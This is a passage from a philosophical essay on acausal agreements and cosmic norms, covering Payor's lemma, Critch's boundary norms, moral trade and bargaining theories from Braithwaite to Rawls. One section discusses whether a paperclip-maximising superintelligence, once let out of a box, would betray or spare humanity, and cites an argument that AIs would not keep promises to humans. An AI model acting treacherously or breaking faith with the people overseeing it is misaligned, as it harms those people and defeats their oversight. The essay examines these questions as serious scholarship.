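| 5 | □(□x → x) | The group verifies that it is trustworthy | Necessitation, applied to step 4 |
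| 6 | x | The group cooperates | Steps 3 and 5 together |

Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) applies the lemma to three agents. Each agent cooperates if it can prove this conditional: if all three can prove that everyone will cooperate, then everyone will. So all three cooperate if they can all prove the conditional. This implication is the lemma's premise, so by the lemma they do cooperate, without simulating one another. Earlier proofs of this kind relied on Löb's theorem, which says that x is provable whenever □x → x is. Critch estimates that his proof takes about six lines of logic, compared with about eighteen for a proof that first establishes Löb's theorem.

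A reader objected that these agents' disposition looks self-destructive. "If □x then x" is automatically true when □x is false, so an agent that could prove that no proof of cooperation exists would cooperate anyway. Payor replied that this case never comes up, because a consistent system of this kind cannot prove that any statement is unprovable. He thinks the underlying idea is sound even if the formalism is a little strange. The idea is that Alice should ask whether Bob would cooperate if she openly did, instead of trying to follow what he thinks she thinks he thinks.

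The lemma also applies well beyond formal arithmetic. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out that the proof works in every normal modal logic, the family of logics that contain both rules. The box could therefore mean something other than "provable", provided the rules still hold. The rules are demanding, though. People often fail to believe what follows from their own beliefs, and civilisations reasoning about strangers would have to use probabilities where the original lemma uses proofs.

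The lemma also has a more basic limit as support for Critch's argument. Abram Demski notes in *Comparing Payor and Loeb* (2025) that if x is provable, the lemma's premise is provable too. The premise is therefore provable exactly when x is, so the lemma helps only if something else makes the premise true. People who write cooperating programs can make it true by giving the programs the right policy, but nobody can do this for civilisations that have never met. Each civilisation would need reason to believe that the others already have such a policy, which is much of what an account of acausal norms was supposed to explain.

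### The same proof for a bad norm

The six-step proof works for any statement x. Let x be "every depositor withdraws her savings today", and suppose the depositors will all withdraw if they verify that a verified run would really happen. The lemma then implies that they all withdraw, even if the bank is sound. Under the same kind of assumption, the proof would also work if x were "every civilisation torments its weakest members".

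A commenter on Demski's post observes that being disposed to bring x about once you believe in it is a way of endorsing x. The commenter calls this disposition "harmful fatalism" when x is bad. An agent should therefore decide whether a norm is worth having before it adopts a policy that would make the norm self-supporting. The lemma explains how agents can settle on a norm without an infinite regress, but they need some other reason to think the norm is good.

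### Where boundaries come from

Critch bases his case for familiar norms on boundaries. By a boundary he means roughly anything that separates the causes on one side from the causes on the other, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence, a firewall or a national border. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. Critch thinks "Copy this season's fashions" seems a shallower norm than "Get my consent before entering my home" because only the second is about respecting a boundary. He applies the same principle to aliens, who should get our consent before visiting Earth, and to civilisations with no causal link to us, which should get it before filling our surroundings with copies of themselves.

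One reader suggested a simpler explanation, that most people care far more about who enters their homes than about what strangers wear. A rule of satisfying strong preferences would usually protect homes too, but not if a large enough crowd badly wanted to come in. Civilisations that agreed to leave each other's homes alone in ordinary cases might therefore be following quite different norms.

In 2023 Critch chose not to argue at length for boundaries, but he argues for them much more fully in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026). The paper starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's work on how people coordinate without communicating. Two people who have agreed to meet in Paris tomorrow, but not where or when, will probably both try the Eiffel Tower at noon, because each expects the other to. Critch imagines a very wide range of civilisations that must each call stealing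 good or bad, all trying to give the most common answer. He defines stealing as violating, without permission, the resource boundaries of an agent or subsystem capable of mutual coordination, in a way that predictably destabilises expectations about control and possession.

Critch argues that civilisations looking for a common answer to whether stealing is good or bad would answer "bad". A civilisation cannot carry out long plans unless it can count on its resources staying where it put them, so it is easy to imagine a successful one that condemns stealing. One that praised stealing would have to use much of its resources to guard everything from everyone. Civilisations looking for a common answer would notice this difference and expect the others to notice it. Critch thinks the argument also applies to stealing between groups and between whole civilisations, because they too can gain from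 trade and lose from conflict.

Much of this conclusion comes from the definition of stealing. An act counts as stealing only if it upsets settled expectations, so we should expect civilisations that need settled expectations to condemn it. Critch deliberately excludes stable predation and parasitism from the definition. A long-established system of slavery, in which everyone can predict who controls whom, might escape it too. Most people who condemn theft think the victim has a claim to what the thief took, and this claim is no weaker if everyone saw the theft coming. The definition also leaves out victims who are incapable of mutual coordination.

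In the comments on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, a critic describes a civilisation of countless agents that all serve one superintelligence, which shuts them down and reclaims their resources whenever they go wrong, much as the critic does with coding agents. Such a civilisation might think that asking permission wastes resources, or might never treat stealing as a moral issue. Critch replies in part that if a larger system takes over an agent's work at most steps, it becomes strange to call the agent an agent, and the boundary belongs around the larger system. That may be right, but it implies that the more completely a system dominates its parts, the fewer boundaries they have for it to respect.

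Critch also says he first noticed that wherever agents persist there are, "almost tautologically", tendencies to respect their boundaries, and only then looked for an English word for this. He says he arrived at stealing this way, and not because humans care about it. It is nearly a tautology that an agent lasts only if others mostly refrain from breaking it open, but the agent can last without showing others the same restraint. A cell, for example, needs its own membrane intact but may live by digesting other cells.

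Boundary norms therefore have some support among parties that interact, depend on stable plans and can hurt one another. Their extension to acausal agreements is mostly an assumption. Agents that cannot affect each other cannot rob or invade each other, and even the alien copies in Critch's example would need someone local to build them. A boundary norm between distant civilisations would mainly govern how each treats the beings within its own reach. Other civilisations would have reason to support it only if they cared about those beings, or about boundaries everywhere. Successful civilisations may extend the norms they learned at home to such cases, as one commenter hoped, but they would not need to do so to protect their own plans.

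### Dai's objections

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written widely on decision theory, asked Critch why civilisations would adopt norms at all. Each might instead work out its ultimate values and merge them with everyone else's, as in Alexander's values handshake. Dai saw no way to tell whether this would happen. If it did, boundaries would matter only as far as they served the joint goal, just as two companies no longer need to respect each other's property once they merge.

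Critch replied that merging leaves a party vulnerable, so the parties would need rules about whether, how and how much to merge. They would have to choose a way of combining their utilities, such as adding or multiplying them. They would also have to guard against a party that had changed itself to have exaggerated preferences.

Suppose two civilisations merge into one agent that maximises the sum of their utilities, and this agent must build either a garden or a library around each of 100 stars. The first civilisation gets 3 units of utility from each garden and the second gets 2 from each library, so the merged agent builds 100 gardens, for a total of 300. If the second civilisation had rewritten itself beforehand to get 20 units from each library, the merged agent would build 100 libraries, for a total of 2,000. Philosophers call a being that captures resources through its enormous utility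 a *utility monster*. The parties could prevent this trick by scaling every utility function to run from 0 to 1, but they would have to agree to do so. They might also have to agree on whether to count a party's current values or the ones it had before it started preparing for the merger.

Critch adds that a joint goal would have to survive attempts by some civilisations to merge among themselves and overthrow it. He concludes that handling boundaries is more fundamental than handling utilities. This is a good reply to the claim that a merger could do without norms. But norms against cheating in a merger protect the parties while they negotiate, and are very different from norms that protect homes and bodies. Even after honest parties merged on fair terms, their joint goal might still require clearing a city to build a library.

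Dai also objected, as the Issawiki commentary did to Alexander's pact, that most of the parties might be AIs with values their makers never intended. He thinks humanity runs a high risk of creating such an AI and sees no reason to consider us unusual. Critch's reply addressed only the question of merging, but his later argument about stealing gives even a paperclip maximiser some reason to recognise norms that make planning easier, since it has plans of its own. It is less clear that such a machine would see any point in mercy or charity. The more such parties there are, the less we can learn about the agreement from human moral philosophy.

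Human moral thinking could mislead us even without runaway AIs. A reviewer of Critch's argument imagined that most civilisations hate logarithmic spirals for some reason we have yet to discover. A norm against spirals would then be widespread, and we would be breaking it without knowing. Critch expects the norms to allow for such ignorance, because everyone would prefer norms that they have time to discover.

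### Recognising a norm and following it

Even if Critch is right about the content of the norms, he does not give them the authority that Bostrom's cosmic norms might have. In the 2026 essay he says that calling something "Schelling-good" is a claim about what answer a large class of agents would converge on, which is not the same as calling it good. An agent can recognise that answer without endorsing it, or endorse it without following it. Critch recalls communities where everyone would have known to answer "bad" if surveyed about premarital sex, though most people were having it.

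Critch's reasons for following the norms are mainly prudential. An agent that keeps to simple, widely recognised rules is easier to trust and avoids lasting hostility. One reader doubted that this was a reason to consult cosmic norms at all. The reader suspected that if civilisations had to coordinate on whether to follow their own moral sense or the cosmic norms, the obvious common answer would be to follow their own moral sense. Critch also wanted people to have a chance to reject the norms, and in 2023 he urged them to take time to decide whether they wanted such norms to affect their judgement.

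The norms would also leave many disputes unsettled, because Critch's claims hold only when other things are equal. Accepting that lying is bad means counting a lie as a reason against a plan, but the plan may still be worth carrying out. Similarly, two civilisations could agree that killing is bad and still disagree about whether any of their wars was justified.

Critch notes that humans often treat one another badly, and he strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey acausal norms. He therefore doesn't offer the norms as a solution to the danger that AI could wipe us out. He does think they address the worry that cosmic norms might require a species to stop trying to survive. Most species that exist want to exist, he argues, and would not agree to a rule against it. That gives every species a reason to oppose a general rule against existing, but a rule against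 one particular species would threaten only that species.

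## The view that the agreement is only a compromise between preferences

Critch predicts decent terms, but he could be wrong even if no bargainer makes a mistake. Each bargainer is trying to get more of what it wants, so the terms depend on what the bargainers want and what they can offer. On the most deflationary view, an acausal agreement is only a compromise between these preferences. It gives us a reason to comply if complying serves our own goals, or if we already had a moral reason to do the same thing, but it has no moral authority of its own. People can hold this view whether or not they believe in moral truth.

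### Clever agents can want anything

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A chess engine is a small-scale example. If a programmer reverses the sign of its scores, the same search will find the best way to lose instead of win.

Oesterheld applies the idea to acausal cooperation. He points out that decision theories are methods for achieving goals, not for revising them. He imagines twenty sadists who enjoy only torture and reason alike, playing Hofstadter's game for hours with a victim instead of money. At one hour per dollar, they get 100 hours in total if they all defect and 760 if they all cooperate, as evidential reasoners would. The sadists have reasoned well and treated one another generously, but the result is 660 more hours of torture,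 so morally they should have defected. Someone could write a decision theory on which agents always do what is right, but a sadist's desires would give her no reason to adopt it.

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not how common they are. Oesterheld expects values and decision procedures to correlate somewhat in practice. His observational evidence against convergence is that Yudkowsky and the writer Brian Tomasik both take non-causal reasoning seriously but have very different values. This evidence is weak, because two people who disagree now might agree after thinking for longer. Still, if capable sadists are even possible, the agreement isn't guaranteed to have moral standing.

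Joining a compromise doesn't improve a party's goals. Oesterheld considers whether an AI's builders could stop worrying about its goals because it would end up serving the common compromise anyway. He answers that its original goals help determine that compromise. If a million equally powerful civilisations each build one AI, each AI contributes only about a millionth of the joint goal. But builders who reason alike might all become careless, which would produce the mixture of unintended goals that Dai feared.

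### Why moral realists can agree

Many moral realists think that moral truths do not depend on what anyone has agreed to. On this view, if torture is wrong, a bargain cannot make it right. These realists therefore reject Bostrom's constitutive ground, on which the host's norms are part of what makes acts right.

Some realists also think that any rational agent who investigated morality would arrive at the truth. Oesterheld says that if such agents also came to want what morality requires, they would mostly have no need to bargain, since they would all have the same values. One exception is a morality that gives different people different aims. In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord describes two women, Mary and Susan, who both think that people should give special weight to their own families. They share a moral theory, but each favors a different family, so they could still gain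 from a trade. If their theory were true, a trade that served both families might well be right, but it would be right because of the theory, and a trade that violated the theory would be wrong even if both women accepted it.

### Trading across a moral disagreement

Ord defines moral trade as trade that differences in people's moral views make possible. In one of his examples, Rebecca defends the right to bear arms and her co-worker Christopher wants gun control. Congress is debating a bill, and each plans to give $1,000 to a charity campaigning on their side. An onlooker points out that the two gifts will cancel out and suggests that they give to Oxfam instead, which they both support. Each would rather spend their own $1,000 campaigning on the bill, but each also prefers $2,000 for Oxfam to two gifts that achieve nothing, so they make the deal.

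The trade can work even if they don't think the gifts cancel exactly. Suppose each believes that their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Rebecca then thinks Christopher's $1,000 cancels only $500 of hers, which leaves her cause $500 ahead without a deal. She should still prefer $2,000 for Oxfam if a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for her campaign. Christopher can make the same calculation. Both gain by their own standards, even though they can't both be right about whose campaigners are better and may not both be right about guns.

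Ord says that moral trade makes things better according to the views of the people trading, but that nothing guarantees it will make the world better. He still expects it to help in general. He argues that if there is a moral truth, our views probably cluster near it, and that if they pointed systematically away from it, moral education and strength of will would do harm too.

This view is reasonable for Rebecca and Christopher, whose deal sends $2,000 to fight poverty. It is much less reassuring for unknown agents, whose goals may have nothing to do with morality. A paperclip maximiser, for example, can be an excellent trading partner even if its preferences are far from the moral truth.

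### An altruist's reason to serve distant values

If acausal agreements are only compromises, there can still be a lot of cooperation, some of it very generous. Oesterheld gives a simple condition for when it pays. Suppose an agent can either do an amount *b* of good by its own values or help a distant agent that faces the same choice. If the distant agent helps, the first agent gets a larger amount *B*. Let *r* be the probability that the distant agent helps if the first one does, and *s* the probability that it helps if the first one doesn't. For an evidential reasoner, helping is worth *rB* and not helping is worth *sB* + *b*, so helping is better when

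*B* > *b* / (*r* − *s*).

If the other agent has an 80% chance of making the same choice, *r* is 0.8 and *s* is 0.2, so helping is worthwhile only if *B* is more than about 1.67 times *b*. If *B* is a hundred times *b*, helping is worthwhile as long as it raises the probability of being helped by more than one percentage point.

An altruist like Oesterheld's suffering reducer might therefore have reason to fund an observatory on behalf of distant agents who value knowledge, without coming to value knowledge herself. If she learned that no such agents existed, her reason would disappear. As long as she has that reason, she has to actually spend resources on other agents' values, because praising them while secretly spending everything on her own would be evidence that her counterparts were doing the same.

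Conduct like this can look just like moral conduct, but Oesterheld thinks the difference in motive matters. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky about two philosophers. One tells people to be selfish because she believes that selfish work in a free market benefits everyone. The other tells people to be altruistic on the grounds that nice people are happier and do better in life. Only the first actually cares about others. Superrational cooperation resembles the second philosopher's altruism, because the agent helps others to get what she already wants. Gary Drescher, whose *Good and Real* (2006) contains the fullest earlier treatment of the idea, hoped to use it to derive an "ought" from an "is". Oesterheld replies that the argument starts with an "ought", namely the agent's own goals.

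Superrational cooperation also picks out beneficiaries in a way that few people would accept as a moral theory. It gives us no reason to help the many philosophers who would defect against their own copies, or young children, or most animals. Oesterheld says he cares about their welfare anyway.

### What each party can count on

When bargaining starts from the outcome with no deal, an agreement that every party joins voluntarily guarantees that each expects to do at least as well by its own values as it would have without the deal. A party that expected to do worse would refuse.

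Nobody signs an acausal agreement, so "voluntarily" has to mean that each party, given its own beliefs and decision theory, judges complying to be at least as good as having no deal. The guarantee also concerns expected outcomes. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* distinguishes a strategy that is *ex ante* optimal (best given what the agent knew when choosing) from one that is *ex post* optimal (best as things turned out). If Alice spends 2 units on Bob's values and Bob doesn't exist, she loses 2 units, even if the gamble was a good one *ex ante*.

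The parties also have to know what would have happened without a deal, which nobody can observe. Christopher has to trust that Rebecca would otherwise have given $1,000 to the gun-rights charity. Ord calls this *counterfactual trust* and considers it a big obstacle to moral trade, even between people who can question each other. Distant agents would have to infer what the other would have done, with no way to ask.

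Finally, the rule for choosing terms has to respect the starting point, and some rules that seem impartial do not. One rescales every party's utility to run from 0 to 1 and then maximises the sum. Treutlein argues against choosing a compromise this way because it can leave a party worse off than with no deal. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same utility functions as before, but Alice has 20 units and Bob has only 1. Without a deal, Alice gets 20 and Bob gets about 1.41. Under the rescaling rule, Alice would spend about 3.7 units on Bob's values, and Bob would spend his single unit on his own. Alice would get about 16.3 and Bob about 4.13, so Alice would do better to refuse. The guarantee can also fail if the starting point includes threats.

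Even when the guarantee holds, both parties could be wrong about what is worth wanting. The terms could also be lopsided, as in the original deal, where Alice took the whole gain. And because the guarantee covers only the parties, an agreement that satisfies it could still be a disaster for somebody else.

### When the stronger party wants paperclips

Humans could be among those left out. Some people hope that if we built a superintelligent AI that wanted only paperclips, it would spare us because of acausal trade or because it suspected that somebody was simulating it. Nate Soares, who proposed functional decision theory with Yudkowsky, argued in 2022 that sound decision theory would not make such an AI treat us well. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* defends hopes of this kind against Soares and traces them back to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson.

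Soares starts from the fact that the AI cooperates only when that gets it more paperclips. In a prisoner's dilemma with a rock that has "cooperate" written on it, the AI would normally defect, since the rock cooperates whatever the AI does. Soares thinks we would be in much the same position as the rock. Suppose people have the AI locked in a box and think there is an even chance that, once free, it would give them half the universe. That is a quarter of the universe in expectation, so they let it out. But they would also have let out a treacherous AI that looked the same to them. Since their choice did not depend on what this AI would do once free, it gains nothing by giving them half the universe. To make their choice depend on that, they would have to understand its mind in great depth, and Soares thinks that people who could do this could probably build an AI that shared their values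 instead.

In the best reply, humanity gets much less than half the universe. Sparing us might take only a tiny fraction of the AI's resources, and somebody else might compensate it. If the many-worlds interpretation is correct, there may be branches in which people like us succeeded in building an AI that shares their values. They could turn some of their matter into paperclips on condition that the AI in our branch lets us live. Their AI, unlike us, might be able to predict ours well enough to make the offer conditional. Soares answers that this would be charity from strangers, not a trade we had made. He also suspects that the surviving branches would have too few resources, and too many different AIs to compensate, to secure very much for us.

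People in this dispute disagree about whether anyone who cares about us could offer the AI enough to spare us, and there is no way to check at present. None of them thinks that decision theory would make the AI kind. A compromise between preferences protects what the parties care about, so if we did survive in this way, it would be because a party with resources wanted us to.

### Whether keeping the bargain could be a duty

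A promise can bind someone who made it for selfish reasons, so a bargain between preferences may also create a duty. Suppose Rebecca has promised to give her $1,000 to Oxfam, then learns that Christopher has already sent his. She could now do more for gun rights by breaking her word, but most people would say she ought to keep it. Ord observes that most forms of consequentialism imply she should break it if nobody can enforce the deal and her reputation is safe. Someone who thinks breaking a promise is always wrong is therefore easier to trade with.

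It is harder to find a promise in an acausal bargain. People normally make promises by communicating, and Alice has never communicated with Bob. He does rely on her, but reliance alone doesn't create an obligation. Kant's neighbours reportedly set their clocks by his afternoon walk, and he did not owe them the walk. Alice's case is different if she adopted her policy of helping *so that* agents like Bob would predict it and help her in return. She has then, in a way, invited him to rely on her and taken the benefit, so failing to help would be a lot like cheating.

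Alice could never cheat a perfect predictor, so a duty would matter when Bob's predictions are imperfect. It would also matter when she learns that he has already helped, because she then loses her evidential reason to do her part. Some agents might not care about the duty even in these cases. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* argues that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its word to people who could not punish it, and that we should not expect it to have anything like human honour.

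So the claim that agreement adds nothing is slightly too strong. Agreeing may create duties between parties who have knowingly relied on each other, although those duties rest on a moral principle about keeping faith that did not come from the bargain. They would not bind anyone who took no part, or require anyone to carry out terms that were wrong to begin with. Even if each of the twenty sadists has let the others count on her, she still ought to let her victim go.

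## The view that the agreement counts only if its terms are fair

Oesterheld's sadists wrong somebody outside their bargain, but a bargain can also treat one of the parties badly. Both may prefer the terms to no deal, but one may accept them only because having no deal would hurt it more than it would hurt the other. Some philosophers think an agreement has moral standing only if its terms are fair, and that the weaker party's acceptance does not show that they are. Much of their debate goes back to a thought experiment about a quarrel between two musicians.

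### The pianist and the trumpeter

Braithwaite (1955), in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, describes two neighbours who can hear each other through the wall. Luke plays classical piano and Matthew plays jazz trumpet, and they want a fair way to divide the evenings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) gives their preferences as follows.

| What happens in an evening | Luke's utility | Matthew's utility |
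|---|---|---|
| Luke plays alone | 1 | 2/9 |
| Matthew plays alone | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neither plays | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both play | 0 | 1/9 |

Each man most enjoys playing alone, and his second choice is to listen to the other. Luke's third choice is silence and his last is both men playing at once, while Matthew ranks those two the other way round.

These utilities run from 0 to 1 for each man separately, so they don't show whose enjoyment is greater. Braithwaite needed a common unit, and the philosopher Patrick Suppes explains how Braithwaite got one in a 1958 review of *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*. Each man has a cautious strategy, which guarantees him as much as possible whatever his neighbour does, and an aggressive strategy, which limits the most his neighbour can get. Braithwaite assumed that each man gains the same amount by switching from caution to aggression while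 the other stays cautious. With the numbers above, one unit of Matthew's utility then equals 1.2 units of Luke's.

Next, following a method of Howard Raiffa's, the arbitrator works out what would happen if each man cared only about finishing as far ahead of the other as possible. Both would play every evening. Starting from that outcome, the arbitrator looks for the division of evenings that benefits the two men equally. Matthew gets 26 of every 43 evenings and Luke gets 17, which leaves each man about 0.7 of Luke's units better off than if both played every evening.

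Matthew gets nine more evenings than Luke because he minds the din of both men playing at once less than Luke does. If the arbitrator kept the same common unit but started from silence, which Matthew minds more, the shares would swap, with 26 evenings for Luke and 17 for Matthew. Under either division, exactly one man plays each evening, so each man's share depends on how much he would dislike something that isn't going to happen.

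Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, called this Matthew's *threat advantage*, and objected: "To each according to his threat advantage is hardly the principle of fairness." He gave a worse case, in which Luke plays violin sonatas and Matthew plays the drums and doesn't care whether Luke plays at the same time. Braithwaite's method would then let Matthew drum whenever he liked.

Rawls accepted the mathematics, and that it might describe how rational egoists behave, but he thought it was a mistake to take the men's preferences and positions as given and then call the result fair. Luke's hatred of noise would more naturally count as a reason to protect him from it than to give him fewer evenings, even if, as a defender of Braithwaite could argue, an arbitrator has to work with people as they are.

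Braithwaite defended his common unit with geometry, and Suppes wasn't sure that two bachelors would let a geometrical argument settle how often each could play. Acausal bargainers might accept such an argument more readily than Luke would, but that wouldn't make the terms any fairer to the party in Luke's position.

### Gauthier's rule against profiting from harm

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to keep the idea of morality as a rational bargain while excluding some of the advantages that Rawls objected to. The bargainers in his *Morals by Agreement* (1986) know their own identities, talents and property, and they need not care about one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this kind of theory, which descends from Thomas Hobbes, with Rawls's Kantian kind, in which people are committed to rules they can justify to each person.

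Gauthier's bargainers may not bring into the bargain any gains they made by leaving someone else worse off than that person would have been in their absence. Gauthier called this condition the *Lockean proviso*. It makes an exception for a person who can avoid becoming worse off only by making someone else worse off.

Suppose Cara and Dan can each grow 10 sacks of grain alone. If Dan raided Cara's barn, he would end up with 12 sacks and she would have 4, because the fighting would destroy the rest. If they dug an irrigation ditch together, they could grow 40 sacks between them. If they bargained from the aftermath of a raid and shared the gains equally, Cara would get 16 sacks and Dan 24. Gauthier has them start from the 10 sacks each can grow alone, so each gets 20 and a raid wouldn't improve Dan's terms.

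Gauthier proposed choosing the terms by a rule called *minimax relative concession*. Each party first works out the most it could get while leaving everyone else no worse off than at the start. For Cara this is 30 sacks, or 20 more than she started with. Her relative concession is the fraction of that gain she gives up. If she settles for 20 sacks, she gives up 10 of the 20-sack gain, so her relative concession is one half. The rule selects the agreement that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible.

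Gauthier later stated the rule in terms of gains, as *maximin proportionate gain*, which means maximizing the smallest fraction of its possible gain that any party receives (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics*). A party that concedes 40% of its possible gain receives the other 60%, so both versions of the rule select the same agreement.

The rule does little for Luke unless the starting point changes. If the musicians applied it starting from both of them playing, Luke would get 4/11 of the evenings, about 16 out of 43, which is slightly worse than under Braithwaite's method. The proviso should help him, but it is hard to apply here. Each man would play undisturbed every evening if the other didn't exist, and no division can give both of them that. Gauthier would presumably forbid Matthew to play just to wear Luke down, but he might still allow Matthew to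 play for practice, even though Luke hears the same noise either way.

Gauthier also changed his mind about why it is rational to keep a bargain. In 1986 he held that a rational agent tries to get as much as possible of what she wants, and should therefore become a *constrained maximiser*, someone disposed to cooperate with others who share that disposition. According to Paul Hurley's review of *Rational Deliberation*, a 2022 collection of Gauthier's essays, he came to think that this conceded too much to the idea that each act should maximise the agent's utility. In the later essays, rational agents follow strategies that together leave no further mutual benefit available. Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma is then rational in its own right, provided the other player cooperates too.

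This later theory seems to support acausal cooperation, but Gauthier did not think efficiency was enough. He said an acceptable outcome must also be relatively fair, and that nobody may improve his own position by making someone else worse off. Hurley reports that Gauthier thought most societies failed on both counts, because an elite group of men had organised them to take most of the benefits.

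Agents that can never interact can't steal from one another. If each would go its own way without a deal, they satisfy the proviso towards each other, however unequal they are. Alice's 10 units and Bob's 5 would then be a proper starting point for bargaining, as long as neither got them by harming someone nearby. But without a deal, the agents might instead threaten things the other cares about, which would change the starting point.

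A paperclip maximiser that killed its makers took its resources by force. Bob could hold this against the machine only if he knew about it, and he could not learn it from a list of the machine's preferences and resources. Any bargaining rule that depends only on what the parties want and have would give the same terms to an agent that inherited 90 units peacefully and one that seized them. Gauthier's theory may not protect the makers either, because its constraints apply among those who stand to gain from cooperating, and the makers can offer nothing once they are dead.

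### Choosing without knowing who you will be

The economist John Harsanyi had already proposed a way to remove threat advantage altogether. In papers from 1953 and 1955, he argued that a moral judgement about society is the preference someone would have if she thought she was equally likely to be any of its members. She has to imagine having each person's tastes as well as their circumstances. If she is rational, she will maximise her expected utility, which equals the average utility of all the members because she is equally likely to be any of them.

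Suppose a society of three people can choose between a policy that gives them utilities of 12, 12 and 3 and another that gives each person 7. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the three expects 9 from the unequal policy and 7 from the equal one, so she chooses the unequal policy. Harsanyi's argument requires utilities that we can compare between people, which Braithwaite had struggled to supply.

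The procedure Rawls described in 1958 was less abstract. The members of an existing society, who know who they are, propose principles for judging complaints about its practices. Everyone must accept the same principles and remain bound by them in future circumstances that nobody can foresee, so each person will be wary of a principle that suits her now. Rawls compared the result to the rules someone would write for a practice if her enemy were going to assign her place in it.

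In Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the parties choose principles together and in advance, behind a *veil of ignorance*. They don't know their own class, talents or idea of a good life, and they have no basis for assigning probabilities to the positions they might occupy. Rawls thought that people choosing once and for all in such ignorance would protect themselves against the worst position, so they would allow social and economic inequalities only if these benefited the worst off. If the numbers in the three-person example stood for income, this principle would favour giving each person 7.

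Harsanyi objected in 1975 that someone who always guarded against the worst outcome could never cross a street. Rawls's defenders can answer that a pedestrian, unlike Rawls's chooser, has some idea of how likely she is to reach the other side. But Harsanyi and Rawls both keep the chooser from knowing who she is and what she wants. Luke couldn't ask for rules that suited pianists, and Matthew couldn't exploit his tolerance for noise, because neither would know which man he was.

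### A commitment made at known odds

Acausal bargainers can place themselves behind something like a veil of ignorance by committing to a policy before they learn whether they will be powerful or weak, as in Alexander's argument for giving the weak extra weight. But such an agent still knows what it values, and it may have a good idea of how likely it is to be powerful.

Suppose A and B want to use the same 100 units of resources for different things. Only one of them will ever control the units, A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. Each agent's utility is the square root of the number of units spent on its values. Without a deal, the winner spends everything on itself, so A's expected utility is 0.9 × √100 = 9 and B's is 0.1 × √100 = 1.

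Because their returns diminish, both agents prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble with the same average. Both can therefore do better by agreeing on a fixed split that whichever agent wins will carry out. A guaranteed 90 units would be worth √90, or about 9.49, to A, and a guaranteed 10 units would be worth about 3.16 to B.

The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains over having no deal. If *x* is the number of units spent on A's values, that product is

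(√*x* − 9) × (√(100 − *x*) − 1).

It is largest when *x* is about 92, which gives A a utility of about 9.57 and B about 2.89. A's share is slightly larger than its 90% chance of winning. Gauthier's rule gives nearly the same answer, about 91 units for A. Neither agent has harmed the other, so the proviso doesn't change this result.

If the agents instead gave their utilities equal weight and maximised the sum, they would spend 50 units on each set of values, and each would get a utility of about 7.07. A would refuse, because it can expect 9 without any agreement. It would turn down any fixed split that gave it fewer than 81 units. The table repeats the calculation for other odds.

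| A's chance of control | Shares for A that leave neither agent worse off | A's share under the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 to 75 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 49 to 91 | 72 |
| 0.9 | 81 to 99 | 92 |
| 0.99 | 98.01 to 99.99 | 99.3 |

The commitment does remove one kind of advantage. Once A has won, it would prefer to keep everything, because it gives up 8 units and gets nothing further in return. By holding itself to the earlier policy, it meets Rawls's demand that nobody be able to discard the rules once they stop suiting them. But A chose that policy knowing that it would probably win, and the terms reflect that knowledge. When agents are ignorant only of the result, their unequal odds still affect the terms they agree to.

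Harsanyi's chooser would reason differently about the same two agents. She has an equal chance of being A, with A's values, or B, with B's values. A's 0.9 chance of winning doesn't affect her chance of being A. She would choose 50 units for each. Someone who wanted the less fortunate agent to do as well as possible would choose the same split, and so would someone whose enemy would decide whether she was A or B.

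An earlier commitment might produce fairer terms. If A and B had settled on a policy before either knew which was more likely to win, each might have put its chance of control at one half, and they would have split the units equally. But an agent that already knows the odds when it comes into existence never had a chance to make that commitment. It would have to honour a commitment it can only imagine having made, and it would need a reason to imagine that one rather than another that would have suited it better.

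An agent that knows its own values also cannot be fully ignorant of how likely it is to control resources. An agent that wants to spread across the galaxy is more likely to end up controlling them than one that wants to leave the galaxy alone, so each can infer something about its odds from what it wants. Hiding the odds completely would require hiding the values too, and an agent that does not know its values has no reason of its own to prefer one agreement to another. Rawls dealt with this problem by having the parties seek goods useful for almost any plan of life, such as income and liberties. Harsanyi had the chooser take on everyone's preferences in turn.

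A could reason in either of these ways, but its own utility function gives it no reason to. An equal split would leave it with nearly two units less expected utility than no deal. It would agree to the split only if it cared about being fair to B, or if someone else gave it a reason to.

### What would make the terms just

Contract theory may not support the claim that acausal agreements have moral authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, contract theorists justify rules by rational agreement, without appealing to an independent moral truth. A and B have also rationally agreed, but contract theorists put conditions on who is agreeing and what they know, and A and B may not meet them.

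Gauthier could probably accept the 91 units that his rule gives A, as long as A hadn't got its 90% chance by harming anyone. Rawls would not have accepted terms like these in 1958. He allowed an inequality only if people in every position could expect to do better with it than without it. A and B have 100 units to share however they divide them, so giving A more doesn't benefit B. An unequal split could meet his condition if the winner could turn the 100 units into 300 by putting A's projects first, and B then received more than 50. But B's gain over having no deal would not satisfy Rawls, because he measured gains from an equal split.

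Rawls also assumed that the parties were equal enough in power that none could normally dominate the others. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) quotes a later passage in which he said that a fair agreement must eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up in a society over time. He said that wealth, political power and native endowments, among other things, should not decide what people get. By that standard, A's odds, like Matthew's tolerance for noise, are irrelevant to justice.

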